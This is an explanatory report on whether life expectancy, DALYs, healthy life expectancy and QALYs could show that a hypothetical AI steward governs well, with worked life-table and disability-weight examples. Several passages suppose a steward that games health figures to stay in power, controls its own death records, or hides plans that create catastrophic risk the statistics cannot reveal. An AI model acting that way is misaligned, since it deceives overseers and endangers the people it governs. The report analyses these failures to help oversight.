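# Life expectancy, DALYs and QALYs as evidence that an AI governs well

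## Why longer, healthier lives might show that an AI governs well

Governments, health agencies and economists use several statistics to describe how long people live and how healthy they are. The oldest is life expectancy. Newer ones, such as the disability-adjusted life year and the quality-adjusted life year, combine length of life with health. Officials use these statistics to compare countries and to decide which treatments to pay for, and critics sometimes use them to judge a government. If an AI system came to govern a society, and people there began to live longer and in better health, the figures would look like good evidence that it governs well. Deciding whether they are good evidence involves statistics, ethics and AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

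### The AI steward and the trouble with asking for its reasons

An AI steward is an AI system that holds governing power over a society and is meant to use it for the people's good. No such system exists. One could come about by law, if a legislature handed over first a budget and then a ministry, or by habit, if officials kept signing decisions they no longer understood well enough to refuse.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes milder versions of an AI steward in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what could go right with AI. He imagines an AI that gets each citizen everything the law entitles them to, and AI tools that work beside judges without replacing them. He goes much further later in the essay, when he asks how people will live once AI does nearly everything better. He suggests an economy of AI systems that hands out resources to people according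 to what those systems think it makes sense to reward. He offers this as one guess among several and says that all of them have "tons of possible problems". Still, an AI that decides what everybody gets, and for what, is effectively a steward.

Citizens who want to know whether to trust a human minister can ask for reasons, read the files and draw on long experience of how people lie. Much of this fails with an AI. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a modern system until its outputs score well, and nobody can yet read those numbers like a memo. The system can explain itself, but the explanation is another output and may not match the computation behind the decision. Amodei hopes that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, will let people search a finished model for hidden biases, though he says only that a mature science "could conceivably" make this possible.

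People who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can still judge its results, just as a patient who cannot follow the pharmacology can tell whether the fever has gone down. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging powerful AI in general by its effects on people's lives. It argues that developers judge their systems by capability, safety, adoption and revenue, none of which shows whether people's lives have improved. It would instead track six kinds of well-being (physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary), with healthy life expectancy and preventable deaths among the physical measures. On this view, falling scores could warn of trouble long before a catastrophe, and lasting improvement would be evidence that people are steering advanced AI toward human ends. The argument examined in this report narrows that last claim to health and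 applies it to an AI that governs. The paper is a conceptual proposal. It includes no trial, and it states that nobody has yet calibrated the weights in its formula.

### Indicators and targets

An indicator is a figure people read to learn how things stand, and a target is a figure that earns someone a reward when it improves. The same number can be either. A hospital's managers use the death rate after surgery as an indicator when they check it to find out how their surgeons are doing. It becomes a target if the health ministry pays the managers a bonus for lowering it. Better surgery would lower the rate, but so would turning away the sickest patients, which is easier. The rate may then fall without any improvement in surgery. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people aim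 at it.

Ruan and colleagues want outsiders to use their scores to monitor AI systems, and they also want the scores to be part of the objective that the systems pursue. That objective would be a weighted sum of profit or output and flourishing, with the weight shifting toward flourishing as AI brings abundance. They list resistance to Goodhart-type failure among their requirements and say that the measure is not ready to serve as an AI's reward on its own. But the two uses conflict even if the measure gets better, because once developers have trained a system to raise a score, a rise in the score mostly confirms that the training worked.

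An indicator can also become a target without training. If an AI steward can work out that people will leave it in power only while life expectancy rises, then life expectancy is its target, regardless of its instructions. This problem is hard to avoid with any check on a ruler, because a check does little unless it has consequences for the ruler.

### Sen's case for mortality as a test

The idea of judging those in charge by death rates is older than the worry about AI, and its best-known defender is the economist Amartya Sen. In *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1995), a lecture for UNICEF, Sen argued that economists can be judged by death rates, even though death is not an economic event, because the things that raise or lower those rates often have plainly economic causes. This is at least a first reason not to dismiss mortality as a test of economic performance.

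Sen's 1998 article "Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure", in the *Economic Journal*, gives three reasons for using mortality this way. People value being alive for its own sake, they need to be alive to do or enjoy anything else they value, and death rates tend to go together with other achievements and failures that are harder to count. The third reason matters most for judging a ruler, because it makes mortality a sign of other things. Whether people die early depends on the diseases around them, on whether they can get health care and what sort of insurance pays for it, on basic schooling, on orderly cities, and on whether modern medical knowledge reaches the villages.

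Income figures miss much of this. A single household cannot buy some of the goods on the list, such as a city without cholera. A few rich people can also raise average income on their own, but they have much less effect on average lifespan, because someone who earns a thousand times what a labourer earns cannot live a thousand times as long.

Sen's examples are mostly about inequality. A household's income doesn't show how the family divides food and medical care between sons and daughters, but the death rates of girls and boys strongly suggest it. In 1990 he had used such comparisons to estimate that more than 100 million women were "missing" from the populations of Asia and North Africa because of unequal care. He also noted that Black American men were less likely to reach old age than men in China or the Indian state of Kerala, despite having incomes many times higher. Sen held that biases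 in economic arrangements often show most clearly in such differences in mortality.

Two features of this case matter when the ruler is an AI. First, the examples work because he splits the figures by sex, race or region, and a national average would have hidden most of what he found. Second, they are mainly examples of failure. When girls die more often than boys, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing much else. The argument for trusting a steward needs a bolder inference, that nothing is seriously wrong where death rates are low.

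### What AI developers promise

AI developers have invited the public to think of AI in terms of survival, and Amodei's 2024 essay does so in the most detail. He assumes "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. He estimates that a few discoveries like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number, since the same few people often make several of them and could have made many of them years sooner. Millions of virtual biologists could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold. Experiments on cells, animals and people take time, so he does not predict a hundredfold speedup. He forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives, including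 a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years.

He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. The trend is weaker support than it sounds because, as he grants, much of that gain came from keeping children alive. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so medicine would have to slow ageing itself to reach an average of 150. As evidence that it can, he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years.

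In a footnote to the same passage, he writes that even if medicine had doubled the human lifespan within the decade, we "may not know it yet", because people would first have to live that long. He therefore wants biomarkers of ageing, bodily signs that researchers can measure now, that are "non-Goodhart-able", meaning that no drug could improve the sign without slowing ageing. So anyone who judged a steward in its first ten years by whether it had doubled the human lifespan would be relying on a proxy for survival.

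The promises have continued since. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei told a panel that a doubling of lifespan in five to ten years was "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. In a September 2026 essay, he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026). In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past*, which covered the video, also notes that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of an "end of disease" on a similar schedule. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19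 November, Amodei spoke of a century of scientific and medical progress in a decade. He added that results so far are early and that clinical trials still need time, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*.

NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* quotes Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, who called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Testing in animals and people takes up most of the 10 to 12 years needed to develop a drug, and finding molecules faster does not shorten that testing. Amodei had answered part of this in 2024. He argued that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work and detecting a small effect takes a huge study, while the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which worked very well,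 were approved in nine months. His argument is fair for a vaccine against an acute infection, but much less convincing for a drug against ageing, whose effect takes decades to appear. NDTV reports that, as of 2026, no AI-designed drug has come into full clinical use.

Even if the optimists are right, their promise concerns AI as a researcher. A cure invented in one country lengthens lives in others, under good and bad governments alike, so a jump in life expectancy after the arrival of powerful AI would by itself be weak evidence about who was governing or how. Commentators easily treat medical progress as evidence about governance. The father of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*, took the telling of that story as a way for the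 public to judge what the company does with its billions. Cures are a reasonable test of a medical research programme but a poorer test of whether anyone should hold power, and Amodei himself gives reasons to keep the two apart. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says his earlier vision was of a civilization that had already dealt with the risks. His September essay, according to The Straits Times' *From anti-war physicist to AI power broker*, warned that AI could outpace human control and urged developers to slow down.

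### The argument in four steps

Put as strongly as its defenders could wish, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Survival in good health matters to almost everyone.
2. The measures track it.
3. A bad ruler would be unlikely to deliver it.
4. So good figures are evidence of a good ruler.

Premise 1 has wide support. Amodei treats the claim that children should not die of preventable disease as one of the easiest moral claims to defend, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has weighed the development of superintelligence in years of life expectancy. Ruan and colleagues cite surveys across many countries in which nearly every person and culture valued physical and mental health. Respondents also valued happiness, meaning, character, relationships and financial security, so the premise is well supported only if it doesn't claim that health is all that matters.

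Premise 2 concerns four measures in particular:

- Period life expectancy is the average length of life a newborn would have if this year's death rates at every age never changed.
- A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is one year of healthy life lost, through early death or through time lived in ill health, so fewer is better.
- Healthy life expectancy (HALE) is life expectancy after a deduction for the average loss of health at each age.
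- A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life that counts for less the worse people judge the state of health in it to be.

A death is hard to dispute and fairly easy to count. The last three measures also depend on someone's judgment of how much a year with depression or without sight should count for.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is appealing because Sen's list is long. To keep a whole population alive into old age, a ruler has to get water, food, schools, clinics and public order roughly right for decades, and an incompetent or careless ruler will probably fail at one of them. We can test this only against the record of human governments, which has cases on both sides and may not settle the question for an AI. The best-known bad rulers were cruel, greedy or inept, and all three faults tend to raise death rates sooner or later. An AI steward could have none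 of these faults and still be bad, if it ran the hospitals superbly while taking away people's say over their own lives, or if it looked after them only for as long as it needed their consent.

Under step 4, good figures are evidence that a steward governs well, but not proof. They count in a steward's favour only to the extent that a bad steward would have been less likely to produce them. If a highly capable bad steward would produce them almost as often as a good one, they should hardly change anyone's mind, however many years of life they represent.

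## What life expectancy and death rates measure

The second premise of the argument for trusting an AI steward is that the measures track survival in good health. Life expectancy is closer to a summary of who died in a given year and how old they were than to a forecast for babies born that year, although a figure such as 79 is easy to misread as a forecast.

### From death rates to a life table

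The simplest measure of mortality is the crude death rate, which is a year's deaths divided by the population. It depends on how old the population is as well as on how dangerous life is. When people have fewer children, the old eventually make up a larger share of the population, and more people die per thousand even if the risk of dying at each age hasn't changed. In *Mortality and Economic Growth*, Vandenbroucke (2022) compared 86 countries between 1960 and 2019 and found that the crude death rate had risen in eight, including Japan, Italy and Spain, although life expectancy had risen in all 86.

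Statisticians have two ways round this. They can calculate an age-adjusted death rate by applying the death rate at each age to a fixed standard population, so that ageing cannot move the result. In the United States this rate fell from 750.5 deaths per 100,000 people in 2023 to 722.1 in 2024, according to the national public health agency, in CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Or they can build a life table, which gives an answer in years. That takes four steps:

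1. For each age, they work out the probability that a person dies before the next birthday, using the year's deaths at that age and the number of people alive at that age. For a British man of 65 in 2002 the probability was 1.7%, a figure from the government paper *Cohort Estimates of Life Expectancy at Age 65*.
2. They imagine 100,000 newborns and apply these probabilities in order, age by age. If 80,000 of them reach 65 and the risk at that age is 1.7%, then 1,360 die during the next year and 78,640 reach 66.
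3. They add up the years lived. The 78,640 survivors contribute a full year each and the 1,360 who die contribute about half a year each, which makes 79,320 years lived at age 65.
4. They add the totals for all ages and divide by 100,000.

If q(x) is the probability of dying at age x and l(x) is the number who reach age x, then l(x+1) = l(x) × (1 − q(x)). Life expectancy at birth is roughly the sum over all ages of [l(x+1) + ½ × l(x) × q(x)], divided by l(0). The ½ is too high for the first year of life, because most babies who die in that year die soon after birth, so statisticians use a smaller fraction. The same table gives life expectancy at later ages. At 65, for example, it is the total years lived after 65 divided by the number who reached 65.

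The calculation applies a single year's death rates to 100,000 hypothetical newborns for their whole lives, though no real person lives under one year's rates. Statistics Netherlands, in *Life expectancy* (2026), therefore describes the result as primarily a summary measure of that year's mortality.

### Period and cohort life expectancy

Period life expectancy comes from a life table built from a single year's death rates. Cohort life expectancy uses the death rates of each year that people born in the same year live through. For a woman who is 26 in 2026, both methods start with the 2026 death rate for 26-year-olds. For the next year of her life, the period method uses the 2026 rate for 27-year-olds, while the cohort method uses the 2027 rate, which statisticians have to project. *Past and projected period and cohort life tables* (2026), from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS),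 puts her remaining life expectancy at 58.0 years by the period method and 62.6 years by the cohort method.

The gap between period and cohort life expectancy is wider at birth. Girls born in the UK in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2, and boys have 79.4 and 86.9. The cohort figures are about seven years higher because the ONS assumes that death rates at most ages will keep falling, in the long run by 1.1% a year. If it assumes 0.5% a year instead, the girls' cohort figure drops to 87.1, and at 1.9% it rises to 94.0. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the ONS puts the gap at around 8 to 10 years, so a forecast based on the period figure would have been too low by about that much.

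Parents who wonder how long their daughter will live want cohort life expectancy. It is a poor test of a ruler, though, because much of it depends on statisticians' projections, and it can't be calculated without them until the whole generation has died. Citizens judging an AI steward in its first decades would therefore have to rely on period life expectancy, which uses only deaths that have already happened. That makes it hard to dispute but also limits what it can show.

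### The fall and recovery around COVID-19

The pandemic changed period life expectancy faster than anything else in recent decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that it was 73.4 years worldwide in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023 (Global Issues, *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says*, 2026), with a low of 71.5 in 2021 (The New Indian Express, *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag*, 2026). The ONS warns users of its tables that the death rates of such unusual years may not last, so the 2021 figure is a poor guide to how long people born that year will live.

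Estimates of the recovery differ. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global life expectancy in 2023 at 73.17 years, as quoted in the International Longevity Alliance's *Global life expectancy is rising once again* (2024), close to WHO's 73.3. The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a research project led from the University of Washington, puts it at 73.8, up from 71.7 in 2021 (Euronews, 2025). The study's full results, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025), put women at 76.3 years in 2019, 74.7 in 2021 and 76.3 in 2023, and men at 71.4, 69.3 and 71.5. WHO has also revised its estimate of the drop. In 2024 it estimated that life expectancy had fallen by 1.8 years to 71.4 in 2021, according to UN News' *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024), but its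 current figures imply a drop of 1.9.

These differences are small compared with the pandemic's effect but larger than an ordinary year's progress. Brazil's life expectancy rose by a little over three months in 2025, from 76.6 to 76.9 years, according to Gazeta News' *Expectativa de vida das mulheres no Brasil supera os 80 anos* (2026). The three world estimates for 2023 are more than half a year apart. A steward that added three months a year to world life expectancy would need more than two years to raise it by the gap between those estimates.

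The starting year matters even more. Suppose an AI steward had taken charge of the world in 2021. By 2023 life expectancy would have risen by nearly two years, mostly because the pandemic was ending. Measured from 2019, there would have been no gain, and measured against the trend before the pandemic, there might well have been a loss. *Temporary shock or lasting scar* (Dowd, Schöley and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 34 high-income countries, estimates what life expectancy would have been if earlier trends had continued, and finds that 31 were still below that level in 2024. A summary from Oxford's Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science, *Has COVID-19 Left a Lasting Scar on Life Expectancy?* (2026), adds that countries such as Norway and Japan, which delayed widespread infection, had deficits that came later and lasted through 2024, but lower mortality over the whole period, so comparing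 countries on the 2024 figures alone would understate how well they did.

US life expectancy reached 79 in 2024, the highest ever according to the CDC, but that was barely above its level ten years earlier. It had peaked just short of 79 in 2014, stayed roughly flat for several years and fallen to just under 76½ in 2021, according to CBS News, before recovering to 78.4 in 2023. Andrew Stokes, who studies population health at Boston University, told Scientific American that the recovery "creates an appearance of momentum" and obscures a slowdown that began before the pandemic.

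### Different achievements with the same figure

Suppose 100 babies are born in a society. Ten die immediately and the other 90 live to exactly 80. Together they live 90 × 80 = 7,200 years, so life expectancy at birth is 72 years.

If the government ends the infant deaths, all 100 people live to 80 and life expectancy is 80. If it instead leaves the infant deaths alone and helps the 90 adults live longer, each adult would have to live to about 89 (8,000 ÷ 90) to reach the same total of 8,000 years of life. Life expectancy rises by eight years either way, but in the second case a tenth of all babies still die and the survivors get nine more years of old age.

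The two achievements also require different skills. Most ways to save infants are old and cheap, and governments have used them widely. Brazil's life expectancy was 45.5 years in 1940, according to figures from the statistics institute IBGE reported by Gazeta News. IBGE counts a 91.8% fall in infant mortality among the main reasons for the rise since then, and also credits better sanitation and antibiotics. No country has reached a life expectancy of 89. Monaco comes closest, at 86.7 years in the UN's projections for 2026, according to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026).

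Preventing a young person's death raises life expectancy more than preventing an old person's, because the young have more years to lose. In the toy society, preventing one death at birth adds as many years as giving 80 old people one more year each. Discussing the fall in American overdose deaths, Mark Mather, a demographer at the nonprofit Population Reference Bureau, said that changes at younger ages affect life expectancy a lot more than changes at older ages (McPhillips 2026, *US life expectancy on track to reach record high*).

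The full life table distinguishes the two societies, because life expectancy at age one doesn't change when the infant deaths end but rises by about nine years when the adults live longer. The average also hides differences between groups, as in Sen's examples. IBGE found that Brazilian men aged 20 to 24 were 4.1 times as likely as women of the same age to die before turning 25, with murder and traffic accidents among the causes. The national life expectancy of 76.9 years doesn't show that difference. A steward's overseers should therefore ask for at least the life table by age, sex and region.

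### What speaks for counting deaths

A life table needs no judgment of anyone's quality of life. It depends on whether people are alive, and doctors hardly ever disagree about that, though they may well disagree about whether a patient's depression is moderate or severe. Death records are also nearly complete in rich countries, where the GBD collaborators report that civil registries recorded 99.6% of deaths in 2015–19.

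Life expectancy doesn't depend on the recorded cause of death, which is much easier to get wrong than whether someone died. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Some of the difference comes from indirect effects, such as hospitals too overwhelmed to treat other patients, and some from deaths that nobody attributed to the virus. A government that recorded its COVID-19 deaths as pneumonia would reduce its official pandemic toll without changing its life expectancy. To hide deaths from the life table, it would have to leave them unregistered or exclude them from the count, for instance by recording newborn deaths as stillbirths.

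*World health by place* (Gorsky and Sirrs, 2017) surveys the health statistics that international bodies published from the League of Nations' yearbooks of the 1920s onwards. Measures of population health, such as life expectancy and infant mortality, appeared consistently, while measures of funding and services came and went with policy fashions. The paper also discusses the critics' view that every indicator reflects choices and values. Life expectancy does too, since it gives a year in a prison cell the same weight as a year at home, but it contains fewer value judgments than its rivals.

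### Where the figures are weak

Outside rich countries, death registration is often poor. Registries recorded an estimated 59.8% of the world's deaths in 2015–19, twice the share of the late 1970s, but only 6.5% in sub-Saharan Africa. Researchers fill the gap with censuses and with surveys that ask women about their children and adults about their brothers and sisters. They then fit statistical models to the available data, and a better model can substantially change the estimated death rates for past decades. The latest round of the Global Burden of Disease study raised its estimates of death rates in sub-Saharan Africa from 1950 to 2021 by an average of 87.3% for ages 5 to 14 and 61.2% for women aged 15 to 29, and lowered them by 13.2% for people over 50.

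An AI steward in a rich country could probably keep a complete register. But the same system would then be both ruler and record-keeper, so the count would be only as trustworthy as the checks that independent people could make on it.

Death rates also respond slowly to changes in how a country is governed. American officials need about 11 months after the end of a year to produce final figures, though *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) used the 99.9% of 2025 death records available by May 2026 and reported a provisional age-adjusted rate of 689.2 per 100,000, 4.6% lower than in 2024. The delay between harm to people's health and their deaths is much longer. Stokes expects high blood pressure and obesity, which helped to slow American progress before the pandemic, to become more common. People who gain weight this year and die of it will mostly do so decades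 from now. Those who die at 85 this year grew up under governments that left office long ago. The death rates in a new steward's early years therefore depend mostly on what happened under its predecessors, and much of its own effect will appear under its successors.

Life expectancy can also rise with help from elsewhere. It rose even in the six countries in Vandenbroucke's sample whose income per person fell between 1960 and 2019, among them Haiti and Madagascar. He suggests that people there may have picked up cheap practices such as hand-washing and oral rehydration, a drink of water, salt and sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea alive. Sen argued for using mortality figures because economic failure shows up in them, but in these countries the figures improved despite six decades of economic failure.

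Finally, a life table does not record how people live. Healthy life expectancy (HALE) partly corrects for this by deducting for illness. In WHO's estimates, it was 62.8 years in 2023, still 0.4 years below its 2019 level, although life expectancy had almost recovered. Neither measure would fall if people lost their friends or the right to vote but stayed healthy.

### A danger that has not struck yet

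Imagine a society in which everyone lives to exactly 80, except that each year there is a 1% chance that something kills the whole population at once. The cause could be an engineered virus, or the steward itself if it has hidden plans. A newborn's chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 45% at the 80th birthday. Adding up these chances for all 80 years gives 54.7 full years of life. The part of a year lived before the catastrophe adds about a quarter of a year on average, so a newborn can expect to live roughly 55 years.

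If everyone lived to 80 unless a catastrophe killed the whole population, and the hidden risk of that catastrophe were 1% a year, published life expectancy would still be 80. Statisticians would have no earlier deaths to count before the catastrophe, and nobody would be left to count them afterwards. A newborn's true life expectancy would be about 55 years, close to the UN's 2026 projection for Nigeria (55.0), the lowest of the 237 countries and territories in Voronoi's ranking. Even a hidden risk of 0.1% a year would lower it to about 77, a larger loss than WHO's estimate of what the pandemic took off world life expectancy in 2021.

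A steward could even raise measured life expectancy through actions that create a hidden risk. It might run dangerous experiments that extend everyone's natural span from 80 to 90 years but also create the 1% yearly risk. The life table would then show a gain of ten years, even though a newborn's real life expectancy had dropped from 80 to about 59.

Cohort life expectancy doesn't solve this, even though it uses projected future death rates. Statisticians base those projections on past rates and expert judgment, and a disaster that has never happened has left no trend to project. Even in the ONS low scenario, long-run death rates fall by 0.5% a year. The GBD collaborators exclude events with no predictable trend over time, which they call "fatal discontinuities", from their main model and add the deaths afterwards. This is a sensible way to record a disaster, but it gives no warning of the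 next one.

A society with the 1% annual risk has about a 90% chance of getting through any ten years unharmed, so ten perfect life tables in a row would be almost as likely there as in a safe society. Inspectors would have to look for the risk directly, for example by examining how the steward secures its laboratories, what it could do if it chose to, and how many accidents it has narrowly avoided.

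## Disability weights, DALYs and healthy life expectancy

DALYs and healthy life expectancy (HALE) both use disability weights to account for illness, which a life table leaves out. A disability weight represents how much health a person with a given condition has lost, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state equivalent to death). Researchers can count how many people are blind, but no instrument measures what share of a person's health blindness takes away. They estimate that share by asking people questions, and the answers have varied greatly with the question and with the people who answered.

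### How researchers count DALYs

Researchers calculate DALYs by adding two parts, which Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, set out as formulas:

- Years of life lost (YLL) = deaths at a given age × remaining life expectancy at that age
- Years lived with disability (YLD) = people with a condition × its disability weight, for each year they live with it

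Suppose that in a small town one person dies 50 years early, and ten people live for 10 years with a condition whose disability weight is 0.2. The death adds 50 years of life lost and the condition adds 10 × 10 × 0.2 = 20 years lived with disability, for a total of 70 DALYs. If researchers run a new survey and lower the weight to 0.05, the condition adds only 10 × 10 × 0.05 = 5 years lived with disability, and the total drops to 55. The town's measured burden has fallen by about a fifth, although the ten people are as ill as before.

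The GBD study counts all 50 lost years in the year of the death but counts illness year by year as people live with it. The town would have 52 DALYs in the first year and 2 in each of the next nine. The annual figure therefore falls much faster when a steward prevents deaths than when it prevents long illnesses.

Researchers also have to decide how many more years each person who died would otherwise have lived. Since its 2010 round, the GBD has taken the longest remaining life expectancy that any country has recorded at each age and used it for everyone. If it used each country's own life table, a child's death would count as a smaller loss in a poor country than in a rich one. Economists who evaluate programmes within one country often use the local table instead. Under either rule, every death adds some years of life lost, even a death at 95, so no government can bring its DALYs down to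 zero. The total also depends on population size, so it can fall just because fewer children are born.

### Where the weights come from

The DALY first appeared in the World Bank's *World Development Report* of 1993. A panel of public health experts defined six classes of disability by how much they limited activities such as work, education and recreation, and gave each class a weight. For the 1996 revision, a panel of ten health experts valued 483 health states, according to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*.

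These experts used a method called the person trade-off, which has two forms. In one, the expert chooses between extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year and extending the lives of a larger number of people with some condition by a year. If the expert finds the two options equally good when the larger number is 1,250, the weight is 1 − 1,000 ÷ 1,250 = 0.2. In the other form, the expert chooses between extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year and curing a larger number of people of the condition for a year. If the options are equally good at 5,000, the weight is 1,000 ÷ 5,000, again 0.2. When the two forms gave different weights, the experts had to revise their answers until the weights matched. Abdi, Bashir and colleagues (2026) describe in *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* how the experts did this for 22 conditions and placed the rest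 by analogy.

Critics objected that a handful of professionals, most of them from rich countries, had set weights for the whole world. Salomon, Vos and colleagues therefore surveyed the general public for the GBD's 2010 round and reported the results in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012). Interviewers visited households in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania and telephoned people in the United States, and anyone could take part in a web survey. In all, 30,230 people answered questions about 220 health states. A typical question described two hypothetical people in everyday words, without naming a disease, and asked which was healthier.

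Answers to such questions rank conditions and suggest how far apart they are. If nearly everyone calls person A healthier than person B, the two states are far apart, and if the answers split evenly, they are about equal. A statistical model turns these splits into positions on a line. The line has no fixed ends, so these answers alone don't show whether the worst condition is nearly as bad as death or only half as bad. To fix the ends, the researchers asked some web respondents about "population health equivalence". *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) used the same kind of question. Respondents choose between saving 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness and saving between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a non-fatal one. If someone considers 5,000 cases of the non-fatal illness as bad as the 1,000 deaths, the implied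 weight is 0.2. The method still used trade-offs between groups of people, though the household respondents were not asked to make them.

The next round added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* reports a correlation of 0.992 between the 2010 and 2013 weights. But the weights changed substantially for some conditions whose descriptions the researchers had reworded, including hearing loss.

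The move from experts to the public changed the weights much more. The table shows weights for five conditions. The figures for paraplegia come from *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014), and those for the other four from *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India* (Chatterjee and Gosselin, 2015).

| Condition | Expert weights (1996) | Public weights (GBD 2010) |
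|---|---|---|
| Terminal cancer, untreated | 0.809 | 0.519 |
| Paraplegia | 0.725 | 0.440 untreated, 0.047 treated |
| Blindness | 0.600 | 0.195 |
| Infertility | 0.180 | 0.011 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 0.119 | 0.281 |

The disability weight for blindness fell by two thirds between 1996 and 2010 because different people were answering a different question. Turner and colleagues explain that the weights originally measured a loss of well-being, then the value society puts on preventing a condition, and since 2010 only a loss of health. An infertile woman, for example, may grieve for years, but few people would call her much less healthy than her neighbour.

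### Age-weighting and discounting

Until the 2010 round, the GBD also weighted years of healthy life by age and by how far in the future they fell. Age-weighting made a year count for less in childhood and old age than in between. Its defenders pointed out that young and middle-aged adults support everyone else. Discounting made future years count for less, usually by 3% a year. At that rate, a healthy year ten years from now counts for 26% less than one today, according to *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment*.

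With discounting, the death 50 years early in the small town would count as about 26 lost years instead of 50, and the death of a newborn who loses 80 years would count as about 30. Discounting alone nearly removes the difference between a death at birth and a death at 30.

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of both adjustments unacceptable. They also accused the DALY's proponents of confusing two tasks that need different information, measuring the burden of disease and deciding where to spend money. This distinction best explains why both adjustments had to be dropped. An age weight is a judgement about whose years matter more to society, and a discount rate is a preference for benefits that come soon. Neither measures how much health anyone has lost, so they no longer fitted once the GBD defined its weights as losses of health. Both the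 GBD and WHO dropped them.

Economists still discount health as well as costs when they compare programmes. If they discounted only costs, a programme would look better value the longer a government delayed it, because its cost would shrink while its benefit stayed the same. Since 2021 WHO's guidance has asked for results both with health discounted at 3% and with no discount, because experts disagree. Anyone who compares a steward's DALYs with older figures has to check which rules produced them.

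### The same patients, different weights

The public surveys were meant to settle whether one set of weights can be used worldwide. Salomon and colleagues reported "highly consistent results" across countries and concluded that people across cultures share values about lost health. In *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (2016), Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues doubted this, partly because over half of the respondents had used the web survey, and 93% of those had been to college or university. Agreement between the household surveys was high except in Bangladesh.

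Neethling and colleagues repeated the survey in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town, using the GBD team's training, software and descriptions. Their 677 respondents compared pairs drawn from 51 health states. The GBD weights accounted for only 44% of the variation in the local ones. An untreated broken forearm had a weight of 0.043 in the GBD and 0.488 in Lavender Hill. Severe intellectual disability had the lowest local weight of the 51 states, 0.040. The researchers concluded that people there, unlike the GBD's respondents, valued physical mobility more than mental ability. That is plausible in a neighbourhood where most households live on about $228 a month or less and someone can lose a job because an arm healed badly.

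Not all of the difference reflects different values, though. In the local results, blindness ranked as less serious than moderately poor sight, and losing both arms as less serious than losing one. These rankings are implausible, so some respondents must have misunderstood or guessed. The team also asked people how many years of life they would give up to be free of certain conditions, but those answers went in the opposite direction from the comparisons, so the team had to borrow the GBD's weights to set the scale. The study is good evidence that a survey in one poor suburb can give very different weights, but weaker evidence of what people there care about.

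Chatterjee and Gosselin's study in India shows how much the choice of disability weights can matter. They calculated how many DALYs a private hospital in Uttar Pradesh had averted by treating 3,445 patients, first with the 1996 weights and then with those of GBD 2010. The patients, treatments and assumed chances of success stayed the same. The total for surgery fell from 11,517 to 9,401, and the total for other treatments rose from 5,168 to 5,537. The estimates for some single treatments changed far more. Dialysis for chronic kidney disease rose from 281 to 1,866 DALYs averted, and abortion fell from 1,649 to 111. Cataract surgery averted the most DALYs of any kind of surgery under the old weights, at 2,599, but only 156 under the new ones, which put planned Caesarean sections first.

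Some of the fall for cataracts occurred because the researchers matched the old weight for blindness with a new weight for moderately poor sight. With the new weight for blindness, the surgery would have averted about 845 DALYs, still only a third of the original figure.

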